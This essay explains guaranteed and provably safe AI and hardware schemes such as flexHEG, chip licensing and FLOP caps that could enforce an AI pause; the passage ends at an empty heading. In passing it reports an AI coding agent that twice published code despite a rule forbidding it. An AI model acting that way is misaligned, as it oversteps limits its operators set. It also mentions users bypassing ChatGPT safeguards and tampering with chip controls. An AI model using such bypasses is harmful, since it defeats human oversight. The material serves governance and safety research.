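# Hardware that could hold an AI pause until provably safe AI is ready

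## Why plans for provably safe AI need time, and why they look to chips

In guaranteed safe AI, developers back the safety of a system with an argument that others can check step by step, much as engineers calculate the load a bridge will bear before anyone drives over it. Provably safe AI is the stricter form, in which the argument has to be a mathematical proof. Nobody has yet produced a general-purpose verified AI system, meaning one that has such a guarantee. Some researchers who want one concede that it may take longer to build than dangerous AI, so they also want a pause, meaning an agreed stop or limit on training more capable models while people keep using existing ones. Several proposals would enforce that pause through the chips that AI runs on.

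### The three parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) and defined it by three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions change its surroundings. A safety specification defines, in mathematical terms, which changes are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

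Suppose a program controls the inlet valve of a pressurised tank. Its one-line specification is that the pressure must never reach 10 bar. The world model assumes that pressure rises by at most 0.2 bar a second with the valve open, that it does not rise with the valve shut, and that the gauge is never off by more than 0.1 bar. The program reads the gauge once a second and shuts the valve for the next second whenever the reading is 9.5 bar or higher. If the true pressure is below 9.8 bar at one reading, it will still be below 9.8 bar at the next. When the gauge shows less than 9.5, the true pressure is below 9.6, so a second with the valve open leaves it below 9.8. When the gauge shows 9.5 or more, the valve shuts and the pressure does not rise. A tank that starts below 9.8 bar therefore never reaches 10.

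Engineers call it formal verification when a machine checks every step of an argument like this one. The checking program can be only a few hundred lines of code, according to Dalrymple and colleagues. People who trust the checker can therefore trust a proof they could never read, even one an AI system found.

The proof covers the tank only as the model describes it. If the valve jams open, the tank can burst even though the proof is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the tank, a one-in-a-million chance of error each second gives a lower bound of about 92 per cent over a day. Over a year the bound is practically zero, so the proof no longer provides any useful assurance, though the tank won't necessarily burst.

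Their definition also allows guarantees weaker than proof, such as a sound upper limit on the probability of harm. They rate verifiers from 0 to 10 and count only the top three levels as strong. Ordinary testing ranks near the bottom because testers can miss failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day of release.

### Why a general system is much harder

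Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot with a rule against harmful advice, which is harder to specify than the valve program's pressure limit. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. The rule could instead forbid advice that the system "believes" to be harmful, but then someone has to read beliefs out of a neural network reliably. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. A measurable stand-in for harm may work well in ordinary use but stop tracking actual harm once a capable system optimises against it.

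The world model also has to include people. The same paper expresses doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and readable, and says such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. It proposes instead that the model allow a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the proof hold for all of them. This would probably make the AI very cautious, since few useful actions are safe no matter what people do.

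As for the verifier, proving even simple properties of ordinary software currently requires scarce specialist labour. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that narrow AI systems, trained only on mathematics and computer science, could do much of this work.

They also answer the complaint that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that an AI system dangerous enough to worry about would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That may be true in principle, but a system could predict the world well with a model that no human can audit, and the guarantee requires a model that people have reason to trust.

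The research is hard and has no firm finishing date, and a safety guarantee covers only the system it was proved for. If one laboratory spends ten years on a verified system while a rival trains an unverified one in two, the proof doesn't protect anyone from the rival's system. Developers also have a financial reason to skip verification. Dalrymple and colleagues expect it to become cheap per system once good specifications and scalable methods exist, which would weaken that incentive. Until then, the first developer to attempt verification pays the full cost, which competitors can avoid by skipping it.

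They write surprisingly little about coordination, given its importance, and they do not call for a pause. They concede that "solving the technical problems is not sufficient if the solutions are not globally implemented", and refer the reader to other authors for the politics. Later they suggest that proof certificates could help rivals cooperate "in a way that requires minimal trust among said parties", and compare this with the inspections that made some nuclear treaties possible. But the certificates could help only once the proofs were finished, which would take years. The argument for holding other developers back until then comes from separate proposals, some of them by the same people.

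### The slowdown debate in December 2026

Calls for a slowdown have multiplied, but no government is known to have agreed to a pause. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. In September the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed an adjustable ceiling on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Six technology companies have a voluntary accord with the White House. On 3 December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to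 have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but none of the milestones limits training. The United States and China have opened a dialogue that is to cover testing methods and a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two presidents agreed on safety management when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American Treasury secretary described something narrower, a shared view that humans must take part in major military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump spoke against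 global AI rules at the same gathering, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Verified AI may need years, and no company can delay that long alone. Its rivals would have to stop as well, and each would want evidence that the others had done so. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that Amodei's September plan already listed the difficulty of checking whether authoritarian states keep their promises.

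### Why the limit falls on computing hardware

Developers build frontier models from data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost and take them across a border unnoticed. Chips, however, are physical objects that fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity, and very few companies can make the best ones. *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus, cites the size of this infrastructure and the near-monopolies in the supply chain as the reasons one chip-based plan is feasible.

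Governments already use chips as a control point. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the second-tier H200, The Straits Times reports, and on 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules, including for data centres abroad where Chinese firms rent computing power. These controls serve to keep the US ahead. They show that a state can restrict a rival's access to chips, but not that rivals would agree to restrict their own.

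The unit for such a ration is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. The run would take some 9,500 years on one H100, or about 35 days on 100,000 of them. An agreement could set a training compute cap, which forbids any training run above a stated total of FLOP.

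FLOP measure the computation that goes into a model. Better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of computation, so a fixed cap becomes less restrictive every year. Amodei considers both compute caps and capability thresholds in his November essay and prefers capability thresholds, according to the Chinese version of UA.News' article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. He has a point that capability is what matters, but somebody has to test for it, usually after the training that produced it, while a chip can count operations as they happen and stop at a set limit.

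Chips both train models and run them, and a pause has to treat the two differently. In training, the chips run data through the model, measure the error, work backwards to find how each parameter contributed to it, and adjust the parameters. They repeat this an enormous number of times, and thousands of chips must constantly exchange results over fast connections. In inference, the ordinary use of a finished model, data passes through in one direction and the parameters stay fixed. By the same rule of thumb, this takes about 2 × N FLOP per token, and a small group of chips can do it. Because of these differences, it is conceivable to build inference-only chips, which run existing models but are impractical for training new ones, and to stop making training-capable chips. But training and inference overlap in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving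 scores, because producing the attempts is inference.

### Attestation and confidential computing

A cap reassures a rival only if the rival can check it. Two techniques from computer security supply most of the machinery.

Attestation is a signed statement of what a chip is or what it ran, made with a key held inside the chip. The manufacturer installs a secret key in each chip and vouches for the matching public key. When the chip loads a program, it computes a fingerprint of the code, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. An outside verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs the fingerprint together with that number. The verifier then checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved programs. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer. A valid reply shows that a chip with a genuine key loaded a particular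 program. It doesn't show that the program is safe, or anything about chips that weren't checked. If somebody extracts the key, or the manufacturer kept a copy, the signature can't be trusted.

Confidential computing protects a program from the owner of the machine on which it runs. The hardware keeps the program's data encrypted or isolated so the owner cannot read or change it, and attestation lets a customer confirm the protection before sending anything secret. Businesses use this when they rent computers in the cloud. During a pause, a laboratory could use it to give a rival evidence of compliance without revealing its secrets. An agreed checking program would examine the laboratory's training records inside the protected area and release only whether the laboratory was under or over the cap.

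Chips face a harsher threat under a pause than in the cloud. A cloud company has a reputation to lose and little reason to attack its customers, but under a pause the party with a motive to cheat may be a government that has the chips in its own buildings for years. Proposals such as the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) respond to this threat by sealing an AI chip in a protective enclosure with a second processor that checks it.

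### Verifying, preventing and responding

Enforcement involves three separate jobs, and a device that does one well may be useless for the others. Verification, one of the three, establishes whether a claim is true. Outsiders currently have no direct way to verify Anthropic's delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev, points out that no outsider saw the original November date and none will see the day pretraining starts. Its author still believes the company moved something, because Anthropic mentioned a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Signed records from the company's chips could replace this kind of indirect inference, at least for the chips the company declares.

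Records do not stop a forbidden act, whereas prevention makes it impossible or impractical, for example through a chip that halts a job at the cap. The same blogger runs AI coding agents under written rules, and one agent twice published code despite a rule in capital letters against doing so. He concluded that "rules are requests and hooks in code are laws". Like such a hook, a hardware limit works even when nobody is watching. It works just as well when the rule is mistaken or the person who sets it is malicious, so prevention raises the question of who controls the limit, which verification mostly avoids.

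Response is what the other parties do once somebody breaks the agreement. They might cut off chip supplies, let the violator's operating licences lapse, impose sanctions or resume training themselves. UA.News notes that the proposal from Altman and Brockman specifies neither a role for government nor any consequence for a company that breaks the rules.

All three jobs bear on breakout, a secret or open return to frontier training. Suppose a state hides 10,000 chips from the others, each as fast as those in the earlier example. The run that took 100,000 chips 35 days would take these about 347 days. If the breakout would become decisive only when the model is finished, those 347 days are the response window, the time in which the others can still act. If they discover the run on day 100, they have about eight months left, but if they discover it on day 330, they have a little over two weeks.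 Signatures and built-in limits on the declared chips don't affect what the hidden ones do. Prevention still helps, because the run takes longer with fewer usable hidden chips, and so does anything that leads to earlier discovery.

### A permanent gate and a temporary limit

Writers on this subject often conflate two purposes for hardware. One is to permanently restrict chips to running code with an accepted proof of safety. The other is to limit AI development temporarily, until such proofs exist.

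A gate cannot give mathematicians time to work out how to prove AI safe, because it needs their results from the day it starts operating. Until someone can write a useful specification for a general AI system, a gate that required proof would block nearly every such system, including those already in use, and a more lenient gate would have to admit code on weaker evidence. A temporary limit needs no theory of safe AI, because the hardware only has to count operations or be unable to perform certain ones. But the limit must hold for as long as the research takes, and someone has to decide when to lift it. Another safeguard, perhaps a gate, must be ready by then, since the limit gives no protection once it is lifted.

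The plan that Nautilus describes is mainly a temporary limit, a stop of perhaps ten years while factories make inference-only chips. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley and one of its authors, adds that the chips could accept only approved models. That would also be a gate, though approval is a much weaker requirement than proof. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's provably compliant hardware is mainly a gate.

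Formal verification may help with the temporary limit long before it can produce safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues list several tasks that need no complicated specification, including making AI chips that provably work only in certain places, expire after a set time or obey a remote off-switch. A counter that halts a chip at a fixed number is much more like the tank controller than like a chatbot. But Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Under a pause, a chip's owner has both the hardware and a reason to attack it.

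## Tegmark, Omohundro and Aguirre on chips that refuse to run unsafe AI

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro assume that AI will one day break into computers as well as the best human hackers, and that some of it will be hostile or work for hostile people. They don't think testing, or training for good behaviour, would hold up against such an opponent. But no AI system can prove a false theorem, however clever it is. They therefore want powerful hardware never to run software that comes without a proof.

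### Proof-carrying code and the hardware that demands it

The software half of the plan is proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in his 1998 doctoral thesis. A developer ships a program with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a written specification. Early proofs covered modest properties such as type safety, which rules out mistakes like treating text as a memory address. Tegmark and Omohundro think AI can find much harder proofs than people can, so specifications could become far more ambitious.

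The other half is provably compliant hardware, which checks a rule before it acts and physically cannot act if the check fails. They call the rule a provable contract. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that trains and runs most AI models, might have a contract to execute nothing without a valid proof. A drone's contract might restrict where it can fly. Provable contracts are meant to be impossible to break, so they wouldn't depend on courts to punish violations as ordinary contracts do.

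People will want to change the rules, so the plan includes provable meta-contracts, which govern how the other contracts are created or amended. A meta-contract might set a voting procedure or require every contract to comply with local law. Whoever held the votes would have great power over what the world's AI chips could run.

Tegmark and Omohundro describe a terrorist group that wants AI to design a virus and drones to spread it. Under their plan, the design software would withhold any design without a safety proof, GPUs would reject uncertified programs, DNA synthesisers would not start and the drones would not take off. Factories would not sell GPUs that lacked the checks. The check on AI chips is one of several, and they don't claim it would be enough alone.

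Producing code that passes the check requires discovering a suitable algorithm, writing the specification, writing the program and finding the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI, and would let AI do the rest. They forbid AI to write the program that checks the proofs.

### One program at the gate

They describe these parts but don't set out a protocol. For example, suppose regulators have set a specification for a GPU under which a program must never write to memory outside its assigned area and must stop within one second if the regulator withdraws permission. A company submits a program that searches for new alloys, along with a file containing its proof.

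A guard circuit on the GPU reads the code and works out the statement that needs proving, which is that these instructions obey both clauses on every possible input. The chip has to derive this statement itself, because otherwise someone could cheat by attaching a valid proof about a different program. The checker then confirms that each line of the proof is an axiom, is an agreed fact about the chip's instructions, or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. The GPU runs the program only if every line passes and the last one is the required statement.

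Checking the proof need not slow the program down much. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that the operating system keep a record of the proofs it has checked, so that each program needs checking only once. On later runs, the chip could compare the code's fingerprint with the stored one. Any altered version would need its own proof.

The regulators now know that the program stays within its memory and stops on command. They have learned nothing about the alloys, because the specification doesn't mention them.

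### Why a small checker is enough

In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) compared a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics. Its checker is about 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the proof. In an imaginary system that writes proofs with only two symbols, a computer can check a 100-symbol proof by reading 100 symbols. But there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, strings of that length, and trying them all at a billion a second would take some 40 trillion years.

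If someone can correctly guess a statement halfway through the proof, the search splits into two much faster searches for 50 symbols each, and the same computer finishes both in 26 days. Tegmark and Omohundro expect language models to be good at suggesting such statements. They cite AI systems that proved 56.5 per cent of MetaMath theorems in 2020 and 82.6 per cent in 2022, and AI has become much better at mathematics since.

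Nobody therefore has to trust the AI that found a proof, or even understand the proof. But people do have to trust more than the 300 lines of Python that check it. The specification must express what its writers meant, and both the step that turns code into a statement and the description of what the chip's instructions do must be correct. The chip must also work as described, even if its owner tries to make it do something else.

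### What would get through on the first day

Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect today's frontier systems, which are neural networks, to pass. They predict that powerful proven systems will mostly be conventional software, because the insides of language models look "far too messy" to verify, though they call this view controversial. A neural network would first learn a task, and a second AI would then study the network and rewrite what it had learned as ordinary code, which could carry a proof.

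Tegmark and Ziming Liu have done this on a very small scale. They trained a network to add binary numbers, and an automated tool extracted its method as Python code. They then proved in Dafny, a verification language, that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. However, addition has a short algorithm and a one-line specification. It is an open question whether anyone can rewrite the abilities of a large language model in this form.

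Until somebody does, a strict gate would block the plan itself along with nearly all other AI. The first step on Tegmark and Omohundro's path is to use AI to discover algorithms, and both that AI and any AI that searches for the proofs are neural networks running on GPUs. They acknowledge that a system may need roughly human-level intelligence to explain its own workings as code, in which case the method would become available only after the AI it is supposed to make safe. They hope that a separate AI with full access to the network can explain those workings earlier.

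Regulators could exempt the computers on which researchers train neural networks, but a dangerous new system would first appear on those computers. They could instead accept weaker specifications, which Tegmark and Omohundro's phrase "risk-commensurate specifications" allows. A current language model might pass the two-clause specification above, since the proof would concern the fairly simple program that runs the network and could ignore the billions of numbers inside the network. Regulators would then know that they could switch the model off, but not what it might do before they did.

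A chip that runs only programs with safety proofs would also reject some safe programs. Tegmark and Omohundro cite Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way. This conclusion applies only when no proof exists, but a chip can check only whether the developer has supplied one, and the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find. Tegmark and Omohundro would probably accept the loss of some safe programs, since they consider provable safety worth considerable inconvenience and possibly enormous expense.

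Tegmark and Omohundro end with a list of challenge problems, including a practical mathematical framework for provably compliant hardware and a formal model of tamper detection, ideally with proof that a device would notice every physically possible attack. So the two things the gate depends on most were still research topics when they proposed it. Chips could also be sabotaged during manufacture. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which someone adds a hidden capacitor to a chip's design. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door.

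Such proofs may be hard even for a mechanical lock, which has a handful of moving parts compared with the tens of billions of transistors in a modern GPU. In *Provably Safe AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) proposed designing a lock that provably nobody can pick. One commenter, who had declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, offered to bet up to $10,000 at long odds that by the end of 2026 nobody would have tried or the attempt would have failed.

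### How much slowdown the 2023 paper asks of hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro write little about the years before the proofs exist. They want society to secure nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, and then GPUs, the factories that make them and the supply chains behind those factories. They add that control of this sector can "limit the rate of advancement of frontier AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work.) The paper is not a plan for a pause, because it gives no target rate, threshold, starting date or condition for ending the limit.

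Their suggested applications, though, include two devices that a pause could use. In the first, which they call throttled AI, a GPU works only while it receives a steady supply of cryptographic tokens. A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them among its chips. If the tokens also expire quickly, the regulator has a kill switch, because every system that depends on them shuts down soon after the supply stops.

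### Omohundro's case against a pause alone

Omohundro and Goldhaber write that a pause by governments to gain time "does not appear to be a stable solution", because if the United States stopped, China or another country could gain an advantage by speeding up. They consider limits on openly released models equally weak, since any group can post a model's parameters online.

They want to rapidly rebuild the world's technology on proofs instead. In their hopeful scenario, groups in 2025 adapt an open AI model to turn existing software into verified replacements, and security holes quickly disappear. Chipmakers use the same AI to design provably secure chips. Governments make treaties that hardware enforces, GPUs change to run only constrained models, and AI keeps improving within those constraints. This did not happen in 2025, and ordinary software is still full of security holes. Goldhaber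 and Omohundro also expected that a serious AI-powered attack, such as one on a power grid, would create sudden demand for secure infrastructure, and they wanted plans ready for that moment.

In the comments under the post, Omohundro was more sympathetic to a pause. He wrote that he had signed the open letter calling for one and that "pausing would be great if it were possible". He expected a short delay at best, and thought it would have lasting value only if people used it to build the components of provable safety.

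His example, however, is one country stopping alone. A pause that rivals could check and enforce on one another would not fail for the same reason, and Omohundro hopes for treaties backed by hardware. He also thinks provable infrastructure could put an absolute limit on the world's total computing power. In his scenario, though, powerful AI helps to design the secure chips, and a pause meant to delay powerful AI would need those chips first. An interim limit would therefore have to rely on simpler hardware.

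### Aguirre's two caps

Tegmark and Omohundro credit the idea of feeding tokens to chips to Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes a fuller interim rule based on the same kind of control. He wants to prevent the development of both superintelligence and AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at the level of top human experts, while letting companies keep making less dangerous tools.

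Aguirre's cap on training compute starts at 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly eight times the training run described in the previous section. 100,000 H100 chips would need about 290 days to reach it. A second cap limits the speed at which an AI system runs to 10²⁰ FLOP a second, about what those chips can do at full theoretical speed, because a system can become dangerous by thinking very fast as well as by being very capable. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that nobody had yet trained a system as large as the first cap allowed, so at that time it would have permitted every existing model and somewhat larger ones.

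The total covers all the computation that went into a model, including preparation of the data. Suppose a laboratory uses 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model, then uses that model to write training data for a smaller one, whose own training takes 3 × 10²⁶. Each run is below the cap, but Aguirre counts the large model's training towards the small one's total, which comes to 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP and breaks the rule. He leaves out trial models that people discard on their own judgement. This is convenient for honest researchers, but a rich laboratory could use many times the cap on experiments, learn from the failures, and count only the best model.

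Aguirre acknowledges that compute caps are a blunt tool, since they use compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. He thinks that unless the caps are quite low, they probably won't prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society, and he expects them mainly to block a runaway to superintelligence. He relies on law to address dangerous systems below the caps, through strict liability for developers and a licensing system with safety requirements that rise with the risk. The caps alone would therefore be looser than a pause on all more capable models.

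### How chips would enforce the caps

In Aguirre's proposal, a "governor", by default the company that sold the chips, licenses each chip to perform a certain amount of computation. When the chip has used that up, it needs a new licence. Each chip accepts only correctly signed messages. Several governors could share control, so that a licence would need, say, three signatures out of five.

Suppose the governor issues licences for 10²⁴ FLOP at a time. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, working at 40 per cent of full speed, uses up one licence in about seven hours. After a thousand licences the model has reached the training cap and the governor issues no more. If the laboratory does something alarming halfway through, the governor can withhold the next licence, and the run will stop within about seven hours.

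This works only if the governor can identify which model the operations went into. A chip can count its operations quite easily, but a laboratory might claim that half of them served an unrelated project. Aguirre proposes that chips also produce signed evidence of the code, data and computation behind each model, which is harder to engineer than counting. Chips could also store a list of other chips they may connect to, which would limit the size of a cluster regardless of what its owner said about the work.

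Aguirre would require regular permission only for tightly connected clusters above 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, or about 1,000 H100s, so most computer owners would never notice the system. He says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version, which manufacturers could switch on through software updates, though a robust version needs new chips. As precedents he cites Apple's remote locking of stolen phones and Intel's sale of processor features that customers unlock later. But a government that owns a data centre and wants to bypass the controls on its chips would be a much stronger opponent than a phone thief.

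The proposal has four political stages. The American government first asks companies to stop any new run that might exceed the cap. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there. Within about a year, the government requires developers to register all runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and chipmakers to build in the controls. The United States, China and other countries able to make advanced chips then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Finally, the chips report directly to that agency, which sets the caps.

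Omohundro's objection applies to the first of these stages, when the United States acts before it has an agreement. Aguirre answers that the United States would threaten to end its pause if other countries did not follow. This threat gives China a reason to join if it fears an American lead more than it values a chance to catch up.

### What would have to be shown before the caps were lifted

Under Aguirre's rules, a model above either cap is banned until an international agreement permits it. The agency may raise the training cap if it considers this safe and advisable, "at say the level of provable safety guarantees". Tegmark and Omohundro's plan requires proofs before anything can run, but Aguirre's would require them only for ending the limit, so it can be used before verified AI exists.

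The word "say" leaves the test rather open, since Aguirre does not specify which properties a developer would have to prove. Elsewhere he defines a guarantee as a probability for some event together with a reason to believe that number, which is weaker than a proof that harm cannot happen. Tegmark allowed for something similar in his talk, arguing that the law should ban AGI that lacks at least quantitative limits on its risk, as it bans the sale of drugs that lack them.

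Some opponents of superintelligence wouldn't make proof the condition for lifting a cap. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* answers no. The page, on the If Anyone Builds It companion website to a book that calls for a halt, argues that proving a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because the mathematics may not match the real world. If that is right, a cap that requires strict proof would never end by its own terms. It could end if it required a convincing estimate of the risk instead, but governments would then have to agree on how much risk is acceptable and who calculates it.

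The limit will also become less effective during the pause. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate held for frontier AI, in five years a run at one hundredth of the limit would match a run at the full limit today. To compensate, the agency would have to lower the limit to about 10²⁵ FLOP, a level at which Aguirre's proposal now requires only registration. In *How can we ensure AI safety going forward?*, Aguirre accepts that rules based on compute "won't work forever" and lists formal safety guarantees among the research that has to continue.

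### The Compute Pause Button

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe how a cap might fit into a larger enforcement scheme, which they call the Compute Pause Button. Most of them are independent researchers, and one works for the campaign group PauseAI. The scheme combines technical limits on chips with systems for tracing them and legal controls on who may make, buy or use them. For each measure, they ask who sets the rule, what enforces it and how anyone would verify compliance. A tax system needs the same three parts: a tax code, deductions from wages and audits.

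Suppose a company wants to train a model with three times the permitted compute. Production quotas have limited the number of chips on the market, and an international registry records who owns them. If the company tries to rent computing power, the cloud provider has to check who it is and what the job is for, and refuse any job above the limit. If it uses its own chips, their licences expire before training finishes. If it gets past all this, auditors may notice that the computing logs don't match the projects it declared. No single measure has to work perfectly, which is an advantage over a plan that depends on one device.

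The technical measures differ a good deal in how soon they could be ready. Al Ramiah and colleagues take their estimates from reports published in 2024:

| Measure | What it limits | Development time | Resistance to tampering | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing through firmware | Operations a chip performs before it needs a new licence | Within a year | Low | Forged licences or altered firmware |
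| Fixed sets | How many chips can exchange data at high speed | Under a year | Medium | Training spread across separate clusters |
| Model locking | Where a trained model can run | One to five years | High, with secure hardware | The developer can still misuse its own model |
| Tamper-proof FLOP cap | Total operations in a training run | Several years | High | One large run split into many small ones |

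Offline licensing is the closest to Aguirre's metered chips. It doesn't need an internet connection, since someone can carry the licence to the data centre on a physical device. A first version needs only new firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that a well-resourced opponent might tamper with the firmware, and a state under a pause would be such an opponent. The firmware version, which governments could have soonest, is therefore the least suited to restraining a rival state. It could still be useful against companies, which have fewer resources and can be sued.

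Fixed sets work only while training needs fast connections between chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues report that Google DeepMind researchers have trained models across separate sites using about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, with similar results. They call the long-term value of fixed sets increasingly questionable and recommend them only alongside measures that track total computation.

Splitting a training run is the main threat to the FLOP cap. If each chip or job starts its count from zero, a company can stop just below the limit, save the partly trained model and continue training it under another name. The count therefore has to include all the computation already used to train the model. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using the flexHEG for this, because its guarantee processors could attach a signed record of past computation to each intermediate result.

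They also suggest keeping the cap up to date by having experts test models on a broad set of tasks and lower the cap whenever a model reaches a given score with less computation than before. If a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP matched one trained with 10²⁷, the cap could fall to 4 × 10²⁶. This is more systematic than asking a committee to guess, but the experts can test only the models they know about. A laboratory that secretly discovered a training method needing much less computation could build a stronger model without exceeding the cap, and its chips would renew their licences as usual.

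## Dalrymple's plan and who would control the chips

David Dalrymple, an AI researcher known as davidad, had the original idea for the flexHEG, which Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest for counting all the computation behind a model. He is also the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and he led Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. He has therefore worked on both verified AI and hardware that could restrain developers who don't have it, but it is less clear how much the work on verified AI depends on the hardware.

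### What would stop everybody else

The programme set out to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper", according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). A gatekeeper is an AI that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. A gatekeeper does not stop a company elsewhere from running a powerful AI without one.

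The programme originally planned to deal with that company through persuasion. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the programme aimed in its 2024 thesis to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so to build consensus that "powerful AI should only deploy through verifiable 'gatekeeper' frameworks". That might persuade grid operators, who already answer to regulators. But the consensus would form only once gatekeepers worked, and a developer who disagreed could ignore it.

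Dalrymple's chips are the obvious candidate for holding back unverified AI until provably safe AI is ready, though this is inferred from Dalrymple's work on both the plan and the chips. ARIA commissioned a series of reports on the flexHEG in 2025, and Dalrymple co-wrote the first. A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), comes closest to saying that the plan depends on the chips. It argues that governments can effectively require safety mechanisms "of whatever kind" only if they can assure one another that "no credible efforts would be able to flout such rules". A law requiring gatekeepers would be one such rule, but the memo never mentions gatekeepers.

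In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) come closer to describing a pause. They imagine that the risk of losing control of AI looks acute, and that states temporarily guarantee to one another that they won't create models more capable than existing ones. A limit on training compute would be a simple way to implement this. They do not make verified AI the condition for ending the pause.

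### Why punishment could come too late

Ordinary law lets people break a rule and punishes them afterwards, which works because the courts are still there after the crime. The memo points out that an AI catastrophe could be so far-reaching that no punishment would matter any more, and concludes that punishment "may not on its own be a viable approach". A successful violator might also become too powerful to punish, so a state that expects its AI to give it military dominance has little reason to fear a fine.

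The memo's second step is that states that would rather obey the rules will still think mainly about who can release more powerful AI sooner if they can't be sure their rivals will obey too. So every strategic player needs high confidence that no player is technically able to break the rules alone.

This conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. Besides punishing a violator afterwards or making violations impossible, the others could catch a violator while there is still time to respond. They would then need to be confident that they could detect a violation in time, which is easier to achieve than making violations impossible.

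The memo requires that there be no technically viable way to bypass the check, even by highly sophisticated physical tampering, without making the chip permanently useless. Decision-makers must also be able to change the rules without new hardware, so the check runs on a general-purpose guarantee processor beside the AI chip. In a talk titled *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) said that formal verification can already rid software of exploitable bugs, but that he was less sure about protecting hardware from physical and electromagnetic attack.

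A pause needs a check that the chip's owner can't bypass, but it equally needs rules that other people can rewrite. A training compute cap has to fall as algorithms improve, and nobody can say in advance exactly what should replace it. But if a chip meets both requirements, whoever holds the signing keys controls it.

### From the chip's owner to a quorum of states

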